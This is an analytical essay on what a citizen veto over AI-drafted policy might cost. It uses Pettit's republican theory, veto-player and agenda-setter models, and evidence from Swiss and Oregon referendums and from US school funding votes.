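# The outcome cost of a citizen veto over AI-proposed policy

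## Citizens as editors of policy, and what their veto could cost

A citizen veto lets citizens, by vote or through a panel, stop a proposed policy but not rewrite it. Some countries already have one for certain kinds of law. In Switzerland, if 50,000 citizens sign a petition within 100 days of a new statute's publication, the statute goes to a national vote, where a majority can reject it. Legislators and officials write the Swiss statutes. If an AI system wrote them instead, or did most of the work for a ministry that issued them under its own name, and citizens kept only the veto, they could block any policy but could not propose or amend one.

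If an AI proposes policy and citizens can veto it, the AI might weigh more evidence than a ministry can, while people keep the power to refuse. But people sometimes refuse things that would have done them good. No country has run such a system, so any estimate of that loss has to come from related cases, such as referendums, legislatures with many checks on them, and experiments in which people overrule an algorithm.

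Governments have so far given AI a much smaller role. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office to help draft and revise laws using AI. In May 2025 the British government announced the first live use of Consult, a tool that sorts free-text replies to public consultations into themes. It was used on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and officials checked its sorting. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of regulations. In all three countries, ministers, legislators or agency heads still decide what becomes law, and citizens have no special veto over what the software produces.

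### The author and the editor

The usual vocabulary for citizens who judge policy without writing it comes from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition of Machiavelli and the American revolutionaries. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) compares the people of a democracy with the author and the editor of a newspaper article. The people as a body have authorial power through elections, where their choice among candidates and programmes pushes would-be governments to search for good policies. Individuals and groups have editorial power, which they use to challenge laws that others have written in their name.

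Pettit ties each power to a mistake it guards against. Both mistakes concern what he calls public reasons, the considerations that everyone in a society's debates accepts as relevant, even if people weigh them differently. A false negative occurs when a government overlooks a policy that public reasons support. The remedy is electoral competition, which gives rivals a motive to find the missing idea. A false positive occurs when a government adopts a policy that serves only a faction, and the remedy is a citizenry able to object.

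The editor metaphor also helps explain why a count of defeated proposals would understate the effect of a citizen veto. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, separates three ways in which an editor controls a newspaper. She may reject or amend an article, writers may censor themselves in anticipation, and she shares responsibility even for an article she leaves unchanged, because she could have stopped it. Citizens with a veto would control policy in the same three ways. A count of defeats would miss every proposal that the proposer (whoever drafts the policy, here an AI system or the body that uses it) dropped or softened in advance. Some of those proposals would have been harmful and others good, and the count would not show how many were of each kind.

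In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) wants citizens to have this control mainly to protect their freedom, not to improve policy. He holds that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere at will in their basic choices, whether or not anybody uses it. On this view, which he calls freedom as non-domination, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Nor can a government justify its power by its results, since a benevolent despot may deliver excellent results and still rule over people who depend on his goodwill. Pettit's historical case is the American colonies in 1766, when the British Parliament repealed the hated Stamp Act but also claimed full authority to bind the colonists by law. The repeal was a good result, but the claim enraged the colonists.

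He then asks whether a ruler of settled virtue would differ from one who merely happens to be kind. He answers that even virtuous people can become corrupt or have lapses, so citizens would still depend on the ruler's will. He grants that the argument would be weaker against rulers who could not lose their virtue, but calls that idea fantastical.

An AI proposer invites that supposition, and Pettit considers a similar case, a state directed by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish. He objects that the robot could not keep the law up to date as culture, technology and people's sense of their own interests change. He adds that even if it could, somebody would have to decide to install it, and later generations would live under the will of those people unless they had a way to ask whether to keep it. The first objection is a forecast for which Pettit offers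 little support, and it looks weaker now than it did in 2019. The point about later generations does not depend on how capable the robot is.

This leaves two different reasons to want a citizen veto. Someone who wants it as insurance against bad policy should be willing to drop it once the proposals are good enough. A republican of Pettit's kind would want citizens to keep some such control however good the proposals became, and would accept worse results in order not to have a master. Both have reason to want to know how much worse the veto makes the results. The republican also needs to know whether some other form of control would secure the same freedom with a smaller loss. Pettit's remarks on the robot suggest one candidate, a periodic vote on whether to keep the whole arrangement instead of a vote on each policy.

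### A challenge that gets a hearing, and a vote that stops a policy

Editing, as Pettit usually describes it, differs from a veto. In the 2002 paper, people argue before a court, tribunal, ombudsman or similar body that public reasons do not support a decision and that the government should amend or reject it. Pettit calls this contestation. A single person can bring a challenge, but she has to give grounds, and she may lose because an impartial body decides whether they are good. The scheme works only if a society has a stock of agreed reasons, the government says what it is doing and why, and people trust the forums that hear the challenge.

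When a majority vetoes a policy by referendum, it gives no reasons and cannot amend the policy, and no impartial body judges its objection. Still, Pettit does not completely separate this kind of veto from editorial power. He names as ancestors of that power the tribunes of Rome, officials of the common people who could veto what the magistrates did, and the scheme of James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican who wanted a small senate to propose laws and a popular assembly to accept or reject them. Replacing Harrington's senate with an AI system gives very nearly the system in question. A citizen veto is therefore a blunt form of editorial power.

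The veto's bluntness matters most for minorities. In the 2019 chapter, Pettit sets aside a veto for every individual as "clearly infeasible". But a majority veto protects only majorities, so a proposal that harms a tenth of the population and pleases the rest will pass. This is one reason contestation by individuals is central to his theory. Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) relies on it to give each person, and not just the people as a whole, a share of control.

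He has a separate argument against government by referendum, and part of it carries over to vetoes. Suppose that three voters answer three connected questions. Each of them is perfectly consistent. (The logical pattern is Pettit's; the subject matter here is only for illustration.)

| | The deficit must fall | If the deficit must fall, fuel tax must rise | Fuel tax must rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Yes | No | No |
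| Voter B | No | Yes | No |
| Voter C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority wants the deficit to fall, accepts that this requires a higher fuel tax, and rejects the higher fuel tax. A legislature can notice and fix such a contradiction, because a governing party that contradicts itself will look foolish at the next election. A mass electorate has no comparable way to review its answers. Pettit concludes that a people who legislated by plebiscite would act without intelligible reasons, and so could not be argued with.

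Pettit is criticizing lawmaking by the electorate. Citizens with only a veto don't write laws, but they can still approve a spending plan in March and reject the tax that pays for it in June, and someone then has to reconcile the two decisions. Pettit remarks in a footnote that the only remedy would be a body with authority to interpret the voters' inconsistent answers, and that such a body would take power away from the people. An AI proposer that redrafts after every rejection would be doing something like that job. How much power it gained would depend on the fallback policy, which applies in the meantime. The fallback is often the status quo, the policy in force when the proposal is made, but it need not be.

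### Forms a citizen veto can take

Under a mandatory referendum, certain proposals go to a vote whether or not anyone has objected. Australia and Switzerland treat constitutional amendments this way, and both require a majority of the states or cantons as well as a majority of voters. In republican Rome, the requirement covered every law. *Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit, 2024) describes how only a magistrate could propose a law, and he had to win a majority for it in an assembly of citizens. Requiring a vote on everything would take the most voter time, and an AI system that drafts quickly would increase that time further.

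A referendum on petition takes place only if enough people ask for it. The Swiss rule for statutes is the standard example. In Italy, 500,000 voters can force a vote on repealing all or part of a law already in force. Requiring a petition spares voters from deciding uncontroversial proposals, but it gives more influence to whoever can afford to collect signatures. Pettit wants the people to control the constitutional framework through citizen-initiated referendums, which he says must be protected against lobbies.

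The third form is a panel of a few hundred citizens, drawn by lot like a jury, who study a proposal and vote on it for everyone else. The nearest thing in Pettit's writing is the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative opinion poll, which Pettit's 2004 paper recommends for decisions such as where to put roads, prisons and airports. The organisers bring together a random sample of perhaps three hundred people, give them information and time to discuss it, and then poll them. The government can use the result to learn what informed opinion looks like, but the result is not binding. In a list of contestatory devices for a lecture, Pettit (2024) also places citizen assemblies among the bodies that protest on citizens' behalf, alongside inspectorates and independent campaigning organisations.

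A panel with a binding veto would have more power than either, and its verdicts would depend partly on chance. If 53% of the whole population would approve a proposal after studying it, a random panel of three hundred would still fail to give it a majority about one time in six. But the panellists would have read the proposal, which most voters in a referendum can't be counted on to do.

### Three yardsticks of cost

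The simplest way to measure the effect of a citizen veto is to see whether policy changes less often where citizens can block laws, since researchers can count laws. A second measure is congruence, meaning how often policy matches what a majority wants. A third is how good the results are, in incomes, health, crime or whatever else the policy was meant to improve. Most people who worry that a veto will do harm are thinking of these results, which are also the hardest to measure because people disagree about which ones count and they take years to appear.

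The measures can conflict. In the 2004 paper Pettit describes a criminal justice system that works well with light sentences, mostly community service. Sooner or later someone who received a light sentence commits a horrifying crime, a politician takes up the case, and the public demands prison. If voters there vetoed a proposal to keep sentences light, the veto would pass the test of congruence because policy would match majority opinion, yet it would fill the prisons at great expense without reducing crime. Pettit's example is hypothetical, but he points to the 1988 US presidential campaign, in which a crime committed by a prisoner on furlough from Massachusetts badly hurt Michael Dukakis, even though the state's crime figures were comparatively good.

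Counting policy changes has a different weakness, because fewer changes are a loss only if the missing ones would have been improvements. Pettit discusses the complaint that too many veto points (places where somebody can stop a decision) produce gridlock. He accepts that it has some force in the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president can each hold up a law, but replies that a moderate dispersal of power avoids the problem. In Australia, he argues, the governing party often lacks control of the Senate, yet the two sides settle most of their standoffs because the government badly wants a compromise. He calls this explanation tentative and subject to empirical checking, and a comparison of two countries that differ in so many ways can hardly support more. It also gives limited reassurance about a citizen veto. Each added party whose consent is required can narrow what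 is able to pass, and an electorate is unusually inflexible. A government can bargain with a handful of senators over the wording of a bill, but several million voters can only answer yes or no to the text in front of them.

### Two errors, and what better proposals do to them

Citizens with a veto can stop a proposal that would have improved on the fallback policy, which is a wrongful rejection, or let through one that makes things worse. The veto's catch rate is the share of harmful proposals they stop.

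These errors resemble Pettit's false negatives and false positives but are not the same. Pettit judges a policy by whether public reasons support it, whereas the standard here is whether it does better than what would otherwise apply. More importantly, Pettit's citizens also hold authorial power, so if the government overlooks a good idea, they can elect someone who has thought of it. Citizens with only a veto cannot put the best policy on the ballot if the AI system never proposes it, and they miss further opportunities whenever they wrongly reject a good proposal.

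Voters who become more suspicious of all proposals will block more harmful ones, but also more good ones. They can reduce both kinds of mistake, approving harmful proposals and blocking good ones, only by getting better at telling the two apart.

Suppose the AI system improves, so that more of its proposals are good and the good ones do more good. The veto then prevents less damage, because there are fewer harmful proposals to catch. If voters keep rejecting good proposals at the same rate, they also forgo more, because there are more good proposals to reject and each is worth more. On those assumptions, the cost of the veto grows as proposals improve. But voters might notice the improvement and reject fewer proposals. If they did so fast enough, wrongful rejections would become rare and the cost would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether voters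 can recognise a better proposal, or learn from a run of good results to trust the proposer, and how quickly. Better drafting does not by itself improve these abilities, and proposals that grow longer and more technical as they improve could weaken them.

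## How each added veto player narrows the range of possible change

Citizens with a veto would seldom be the only people able to stop a policy. In most democracies, a governing party or coalition has to support a law and at least one chamber has to pass it, and in some countries a president can refuse to sign it. The effect of adding a citizen veto depends on what these others would have allowed without it.

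The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the best-known theory of how veto players limit policy change. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. He calls those created by a constitution, such as presidents and legislative chambers, institutional veto players. A party in a governing coalition is a partisan veto player if it can bring down the majority, even though the constitution never mentions it.

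In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) counts veto players by starting with the bodies whose consent the constitution requires. Where a stable majority controls one of these bodies, he replaces that body with the parties that form the majority. He then leaves out any player that would accept every change the others could agree on. By this count, Britain normally has one veto player, its governing party, and the United States has three.

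### The winset and the core

Tsebelis places policies on one or more scales and gives each veto player an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone. He assumes that a player prefers whichever of two policies is nearer to its ideal point. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. He uses its size to measure how open a system is to change, partly because a small winset allows only small changes, which players may not think are worth the trouble of passing a law.

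Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures spending on flood defences, and the status quo is 3. The government's ideal is 8, five points away, so it prefers any level above 3, up to 10, to the status quo. A chamber with a veto has an ideal of 6, three points away, so it prefers any level between 3 and 9. The winset is the range both prefer to the status quo, which runs from 3 to 9.

Citizens can also be given a veto by majority vote. On a single scale, the median citizen decides the result of that vote, because half the voters want at least as much spending as she does and half want no more. The effect of the veto depends on her position on that scale.

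| Median citizen's ideal | Policies she prefers to 3 | Policies that all three prefer to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No citizen veto | | Between 3 and 9 |
| 7 | Above 3, up to 10 | Between 3 and 9 |
| 4 | Between 3 and 5 | Between 3 and 5 |
| 2 | Between 1 and 3 | None |

If the median citizen's ideal is 7, the citizen veto changes nothing. Her ideal lies between the chamber's 6 and the government's 8, so whenever both of them are nearer to a proposal than to the status quo, she is too. Tsebelis calls a player in this position absorbed. With a median of 4, the winset shrinks to a third of its former width, and with a median of 2, no change is possible.

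The unanimity core is the set of policies that nobody can change because any move would make at least one veto player worse off. On a single scale, it runs between the two outermost ideal points, here from 6 to 8. A citizen median of 7 leaves the core unchanged. A median of 4 extends it to run from 4 to 8, and a median of 2 extends it to run from 2 to 8, which includes the status quo of 3. A median of 9 extends it to run from 6 to 9. Citizens would then still accept any increase from 3 that the chamber accepts, but if spending stood at 8.5, they would block the cut that the government and the chamber both wanted.

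Tsebelis showed that adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. He also showed that moving a veto player further from the others along the same line has the same kind of effect.

Government ordinances in France need the president's signature, but his power to refuse it hardly matters when he and the parliamentary majority come from the same side. In 1986 they came from opposite sides. The right-wing majority tried to legislate by ordinance, and François Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A government that faced a citizen veto on only some kinds of decision would have the same reason to use the kinds the veto didn't cover.

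Until the Single European Act of 1987, ministers in the European Union's Council in practice decided by unanimity, so every government was a veto player. The Act introduced qualified majority voting for many subjects, which removed each government's veto over them. Tsebelis notes that hundreds of laws followed and that Europe completed its single market within five years. But the governments had adopted the new voting rule largely because they wanted the single market, so this example does not show how much of the change the rule itself caused.

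### When citizens stand apart

A citizen veto therefore narrows the range of possible change only where the median citizen's preferences differ from those of the existing veto players. Hug and Schulz (2007), in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*, examine the EU's constitutional treaty, which ten member states planned to put to a popular vote. They argue that a referendum's effect depends on when the government announces it, on the other ratification rules, and on what parliament and voters each want. In France and the Netherlands, the large parties in parliament mostly backed the treaty, but voters in both countries rejected it in 2005.

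Citizens may also be right to block a change. The median citizen, whose ideal is 4, is one point away from the status quo and would be four points away from the government's ideal of 8. Given her preferences, she is right to refuse a proposal of 8. The government may think the country has missed something good, and it may even be correct, but the winset doesn't show whether it is. It shows only that the government and the chamber would have agreed on something between 5 and 9 and that citizens stopped them.

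In this example citizens received a veto in addition to the chamber's. If they took over the chamber's veto instead, the number of veto players would stay the same and the winset could widen or shrink. With a median citizen at 7, it would widen to everything above 3, because the government and the median citizen both prefer even a 10 to a 3. With a median citizen at 4, it would shrink to between 3 and 5. So a system in which a government issues AI-drafted policy and citizens hold the only other veto might change policy more easily than a present-day parliament does, although people who expect gridlock from such a system usually assume that the citizen veto is added to the existing ones.

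Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, makes a similar distinction among referendums. When citizens can demand a vote on a law that the legislature wrote, the median voter joins the existing veto players. The status quo becomes harder to change, and policy moves closer to the median voter even if no vote is held. He cites the British constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, who in 1890 called the referendum "at the same time democratic and conservative". But when a single actor can both call the vote and write the question, the referendum bypasses the legislature, and its members lose their vetoes. Hug and Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players and Referendums Around the World*, compared referendum rules across countries and concluded that earlier research largely supports the theory's predictions, though Tsebelis was assessing his own theory.

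### Several issues at once, and divided groups

Most policies involve more than one choice, which makes absorption less likely. The flood defence example could have a second scale for who pays, where 0 means national taxpayers bear the whole cost and 10 means the owners of the protected property do. The status quo, the government and the chamber are all at 5 on this scale, while citizens are at 9 because most of them live on high ground. On spending, the citizens' median is still 7, between the government and the chamber.

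Now someone proposes spending of 6 and a funding position of 3. The government and the chamber are both nearer to this than to the status quo. The citizens reject it because they are about 6.1 points from it and 5.7 from the status quo. A citizen can sit between the government and the chamber on the main question and still not be absorbed, because with two scales she has to lie on the line that joins them. With three existing veto players, she has to lie within the triangle they form. An AI system that drafted long packages would add scales, and each scale would give citizens another way to fall outside the existing veto players' range.

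A group, unlike a person, has no single ideal point. Tsebelis handles this with the yolk, which on two scales is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members in half. Its centre stands for the group's position. If the centre is at distance *d* from the status quo and the yolk's radius is *r*, everything a majority prefers to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. The yolk tends to be larger when members' views are scattered, and a larger yolk leaves more room for change because a proposer can look for a majority in more places.

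Tsebelis uses this to explain how American policy can change even when the status quo lies between the president, the House and the Senate. If each were a single person, nothing could pass. Because the House and Senate are divided bodies, small changes can pass, and he suggests that this is why Bill Clinton's ambitious health plan failed while modest reforms later succeeded. He offers the case as an illustration and does not measure anyone's position. A yolk usually shrinks as the number of voters grows, and for an electorate of millions it is close to a point. A citizen veto would then be almost as firm as a single person's.

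### The gridlock interval in the United States

A rule that requires more than a simple majority can also create veto players. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the vote that matters in the US Congress is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a president's veto, rather than the one that gives a bill a bare majority. In a filibuster, senators hold up a bill by refusing to let debate close.

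Suppose the Senate is the only chamber, its 100 members are lined up from left to right, and the president is well to the left. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 if everyone votes. A bill that moves policy to the left needs 60 votes, so it fails unless the 60th senator from the left prefers it. The president will veto a bill that moves policy to the right, so it needs 67 votes and fails unless the 34th senator from the left prefers it. Any status quo between the 34th and the 60th senator stays in place. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval.

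Krehbiel finds that deadlock is the normal condition even when one party holds both Congress and the presidency, since that party rarely has 60 senators. For the same reason, the laws that do pass usually have support from both parties.

Adding a national citizen veto to this system's existing rules might prevent little additional change. If the median voter stood somewhere between the 34th and the 60th senator, those rules would already block everything she would block. Her veto would matter only if she fell outside that range. A citizen veto could be a real constraint in a country like Britain, where the core is the single point that the governing party prefers. Adding the veto to the existing rules there would enlarge the core wherever the median citizen differed from the government.

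### Ganghof's criticisms

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) regards as common sense the basic idea that people who can block a policy will block what they dislike. He objects that researchers have so much freedom in deciding who the players are and what they want that they can almost always find a veto-player explanation after the event.

Ganghof discusses a study of British pension reform. The British government should have been a single veto player and free to act, yet it watered down its plan. The study accounted for this by splitting the executive into several players, but Ganghof points out that the ministers may simply have changed their minds about what the original plan would cost them. Tsebelis expects that courts usually won't count as additional veto players, because the parties that appoint judges choose people with acceptable views. But in Germany,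 although parties and judges both believe that the state should tax different kinds of income equally, parties also have budgets and elections to worry about. When the constitutional court applied the principle strictly, it became a crucial veto player on taxes.

For a citizen veto, the law largely settles who counts as a veto player. One exception is a vote held only on petition, where the median citizen has no say unless someone first collects the signatures.

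Ganghof's point about preferences matters more. Politicians usually judge a tax rate by what they think it will do for growth, fairness or their chances of staying in office. After the United States cut its top rates in 1986, Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts about as large as those of Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in Britain. Tsebelis reads this as evidence that governments with few veto players can adapt quickly. Ganghof argues that left-wing parties wanted the cuts because finance ministers everywhere had changed their beliefs about the effects of high rates. If so, parties within each country may also have moved closer together on tax rates, and the number of veto players would have mattered little.

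The same applies to the citizen whose ideal is 4. Her position on flood defences depends on how much damage she expects from floods and how much of it she thinks the defences would prevent. If she is wrong about either, she may wrongfully reject a proposal that would have served her own aims, and this error cannot be identified from the geometry of the winset. Good information can therefore move her ideal point and, with it, the winset.

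Ganghof also doubts that veto players accept every gain, however slight. An opposition party may refuse a small improvement because passing it would make the government look competent. He measures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal that a player will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is always one. Ganghof had parties in mind, but voters who resent a government or distrust a machine could behave the same way. If the absorbed citizens, whose median is 7, have a ratio of 0.6, they will accept only policies within 2.4 points of 7, because the status quo is four points away. The winset then shrinks from between 3 and 9 to between 4.6 and 9. These citizens would vote down a small move toward their own ideal, such as one from 3 to 4, even though they agree with the government on direction.

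Tsebelis anticipated some of these objections. He grants that a coalition party will sometimes accept a policy it dislikes to keep the government together, and that it is not a veto player when it does. He counts a constitutional court as a veto player when it interprets the constitution. He also concedes that researchers often cannot locate the status quo before a bill appears, so he predicts the average amount of change across many bills, not the outcome of any single bill.

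Tsebelis's best reply to the charge that nothing could refute the theory concerns budget deficits. A rival account holds that governments with many veto players run larger deficits because each player demands a share of the money. Tsebelis predicts only that such governments will keep whatever habits they have, and he points out that Switzerland, with many veto players, has kept its deficits low. The two accounts do differ here, but one country is weak evidence. The reply also doesn't resolve Ganghof's doubts about measurement. In the tests Ganghof examines, party positions come from experts' rough placings on a left-right scale, and he thinks researchers would blame those placings before they gave up the theory.

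The reasoning from positions to winsets is sound if one accepts the assumptions about preferences. Ganghof's criticism applies to claims to know those positions. This is a serious problem for predicting the cost of a citizen veto, because many voters may form a settled position on a new, technical proposal only in response to a campaign.

### Stability and quality

Tsebelis declines to say whether a small winset is good or bad. He observes that people who like the status quo will want a system that is hard to change, while people who dislike it will want one that is easy to change.

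The scales do not capture how well a policy is made, which is what a better AI proposer is supposed to improve. If a well-designed flood programme protects more homes for the same money, and everybody values this as much as a policy two points closer to their own position, the median citizen at 4, who would previously accept nothing above 5, now accepts anything below 7. The government and the chamber also accept a wider range, and the winset, which ran from 3 to 5, now runs from 1 to 7. But if the median citizen does not believe the programme is better, she will still reject anything above 5, even if the government and the chamber are convinced.

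## The fallback policy and the price of a rejection

A winset contains every policy that could pass, but someone has to choose which one to put to a vote. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal built the standard model of that choice in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (1978). In many votes on public spending, one group, which they call the agenda setter, has a monopoly on proposals, and voters can only accept or refuse its offer. Romer and Rosenthal therefore objected to the usual assumption that spending settles at the median voter's ideal, an assumption that makes sense when two candidates compete for votes by offering budgets.

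### A single offer

In the flood defence example without the second chamber, the proposer's ideal is 8, the median citizen's is 4, and each knows the other's. The proposer makes one offer, and citizens accept it if it is at least as close to 4 as the fallback is. As Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) put it in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, a proposal can move policy away from the fallback by up to twice the distance between the fallback and the citizens' ideal.

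If the fallback is 3, the proposer can therefore get 5. If it is 0, the proposer can get 8, which is what it would choose if citizens had no veto. If it is 4, citizens already have what they want and will refuse any change. A fallback of 6 also stays in place, because citizens want to spend less and the proposer will not offer that.

Whenever a proposal passes in these examples, citizens end up as far from their ideal as the fallback would have left them. With a fallback of 3 they get 5, and both are one point from their ideal of 4. The veto guarantees citizens the value of the fallback, and the proposer keeps the whole gain from moving away from it. If a rejection would be a disaster, citizens will accept almost anything, so the veto protects them from very little. The veto protects them well when they find the fallback tolerable, but a reform then has to beat that fallback to pass.

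All this assumes that the proposer wants more than citizens do. A proposer that wanted 4 would offer 4 whatever the fallback was. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied budget votes in 544 New York school districts and found that large districts acted more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed something closer to what the median voter wanted. With an AI proposer, much would depend on whose aims its drafts served.

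In this version of the model, citizens never reject a proposal, because the proposer knows exactly what they will accept. Real voters do reject proposals, partly because proposers misjudge them. Kim and colleagues work through a case in which the proposer doesn't know the citizens' ideal. On the flood scale, the fallback is 0 and the citizens' ideal is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 8. If the proposer's losses grow with the square of the outcome's distance from 8, it does best by proposing about 5.3, and citizens refuse one time in three. Citizens who refuse prefer 0 to 5.3. But if their ideal is 2, both they and the proposer would have preferred 3 to the fallback, and a single yes-or-no vote on 5.3 doesn't let them choose it.

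### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon's school districts were a good test of the theory. Administrators drafted each district's budget, and voters accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, a district could hold more votes in the same year, up to a legal limit. If no budget passed, the district had only outside grants and the money the state constitution allowed it to raise without a vote. In many districts, that was too little to run the schools.

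Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed the votes of 111 districts on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. If administrators were using the fallback as a threat, they should have asked for more money where the fallback would close the schools. After allowing for family income, the cost to the taxpayer and the number of pupils per family, the researchers estimated that the threat worked where the fallback was below $211 per pupil. The average first proposal was $957. A fallback just below $211 raised proposed spending by an estimated 14.3% compared with one just above it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 25%.

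Voters' beliefs about the fallback seem to have mattered more than the fallback itself. Each district also received state aid, averaging $229 per pupil, which it would have kept after a rejection. Spending in Oregon fitted a model in which voters ignored this aid almost completely. If they had counted it, nearly every district's fallback would have exceeded $211, and administrators would have lost most of their leverage. Ladha and colleagues inferred voters' ignorance of the aid from budgets, without asking any voters. Some schools also closed after failed votes, so the threat of closure was sometimes real.

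*Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) extends the theory to a proposer who alone knows what a rejection would lead to. Voters then have to look to the proposal for evidence of those consequences. A ministry that drafted policy with AI could easily be in the proposer's position, because it could model what would follow a rejection far more thoroughly than most citizens could.

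In May 1987, 55.54% of Oregon voters approved a measure that changed the fallback by letting school districts keep levying the previous year's property tax without a new vote (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*). Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used the change to test the theory again in *The twilight of the setter*. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low, and from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that the new rule sharply limited administrators' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is better evidence than the 1971 comparison because the rule changed across the whole state at once, whereas districts with low and high fallbacks in 1971 may have differed in other ways.

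The old rule could do real damage when voters still rejected a levy. *Voters Threaten District Closures* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) describes the town of Sandy, where voters rejected the school levy three times in one year. The board cut $114,000 from the budget and warned that the schools would close unless voters approved a $2.2 million tax, an increase of $14 for the average homeowner. The levy failed by 35 votes, and the schools closed.

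Rejections did milder harm under the new rule, but to many more districts at once. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*, from September 1987, reported nine closures since 1976. That autumn, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 65,000 pupils, were operating on the previous year's levy. Hillsboro cut 50 teachers, and La Grande stopped paying for rural pupils' transport and all after-school activities. Gresham's superintendent complained that the safety net had given communities "a false sense of security".

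### The cost of a narrow defeat

Researchers have compared districts where a school-funding vote barely passed with districts where one barely failed, to test whether the rejected money would have been worth its cost. The outcome of such a close vote is largely luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

Boyson and Liu (2024) made this comparison in 1,256 California elections on school bonds, which pay for buildings and equipment. Where bonds narrowly passed, capital spending, test scores and home prices rose for up to four years. Home buyers in the district also take on the tax that repays the bond, so they apparently thought the schools were worth the tax. E. Jason Baron, in *School Spending and Student Outcomes*, used close votes in Wisconsin and found that extra money for running costs raised test scores and college enrolment and lowered dropout rates. *When Money Matters Most*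 (2024), which covers close tax votes in nine states and close bond votes in eight, also finds gains in achievement, especially in mathematics and when the money was for running costs.

*Direct Democracy and Administrative Disruption* (2017) examines tax votes in Ohio. It argues that bargaining between voters and officials can also disrupt administration, as officials whose referendums fail try to shield core functions from the cuts.

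So when a narrow majority of voters rejected these proposals, they probably gave up something valuable. The method can't show whether the same is true of proposals that lost by twenty points, which voters may have been right to reject.

### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's fallback

In the basic model, the fallback is set outside the model. But most laws stay in force until someone changes them, so citizens who vote on a law are also choosing the fallback for the next vote.

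Suppose flood spending stands at 4, the citizens' ideal, and the proposer still wants 8. After a storm, everyone agrees that spending should be 8 for this year only. If the increase expires after a year, citizens should vote for it. If it stays until somebody changes it, they have good reason to refuse, because only the proposer can put a cut to the vote and it doesn't want to go back to 4. Accepting the lasting increase would leave citizens four points better off for one year and four points worse off in every normal year after that.

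Citizens would have reason to refuse a temporary cut as well. If a budget crisis made everyone want 2 this year, a cut that stayed in force would make 2 the fallback for next year, which would let the proposer get 6. Citizens would then stay two points from their ideal.

Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper's *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016) treats this problem generally. It models two parties who must both agree to any change and whose preferences shift with circumstances. Each fears that a concession suited to present conditions will be hard to undo, so parties who want nearly the same things can act as if they were far apart. Dziuda and Loeper show that, under fairly mild conditions, a fixed fallback to which policy returns automatically improves the results.

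The citizens' difficulty also arises because only one party can propose policy. In David Baron's *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (1996), programmes also continue until someone changes them, but different members of a legislature get the chance to propose, and policy moves over time towards the median member's ideal. If citizens could put their own cut to the vote, they would have much less to fear from a temporary increase.

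A lasting fallback has advantages too. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (2014), model two parties who divide a fixed budget each period between a public good, which benefits both, and payments to themselves. They compare a rule under which spending on the public good stops unless the parties agree on it afresh with one under which it continues until they change it. The continuing rule leads to more spending on the public good. Both parties can expect to do better under it if they are patient, power changes hands often and their views are not far apart.

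The same economists, working with Jan Zápal, later found that either rule alone usually leads to inefficient decisions over time. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* recommends some flexibility, such as letting parties choose which rule applies, adding sunset clauses, or tying spending to circumstances. If a flood budget rose by a set amount after a storm and then fell again, citizens wouldn't have to choose between going without help now and paying too much later.

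### Choosing what follows a "No"

The rule for what happens after a rejection can matter as much as the veto itself. The table applies four such rules to the flood example, with last year's spending at 3, citizens at 4 and the proposer at 8. The levels for an older law and for the expert body are illustrative.

| What follows a "No" | Fallback | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's budget continues | 3 | 5 |
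| The service shuts down | 0 | 8 |
| The current law expires and an older one returns | 1 | 7 |
| An expert body sets the level | 6 | 6 |

Shutdown gives the proposer the most power and does the most harm if voters reject a proposal by mistake. Continuing last year's budget gives citizens the strongest veto of the four, but it protects a bad budget as much as a good one. The effect of expiry depends on what the older law provided, which may be nothing.

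An expert default can help citizens or defeat the purpose of the veto, depending on who sets it. If an independent body set the default at 4, the proposer would lose all its leverage. If the AI system that drafted the proposal also drafted the default, citizens who refused a level of 8 might get 7.9. The veto would then hardly constrain the proposer, even though citizens could still reject any proposal.

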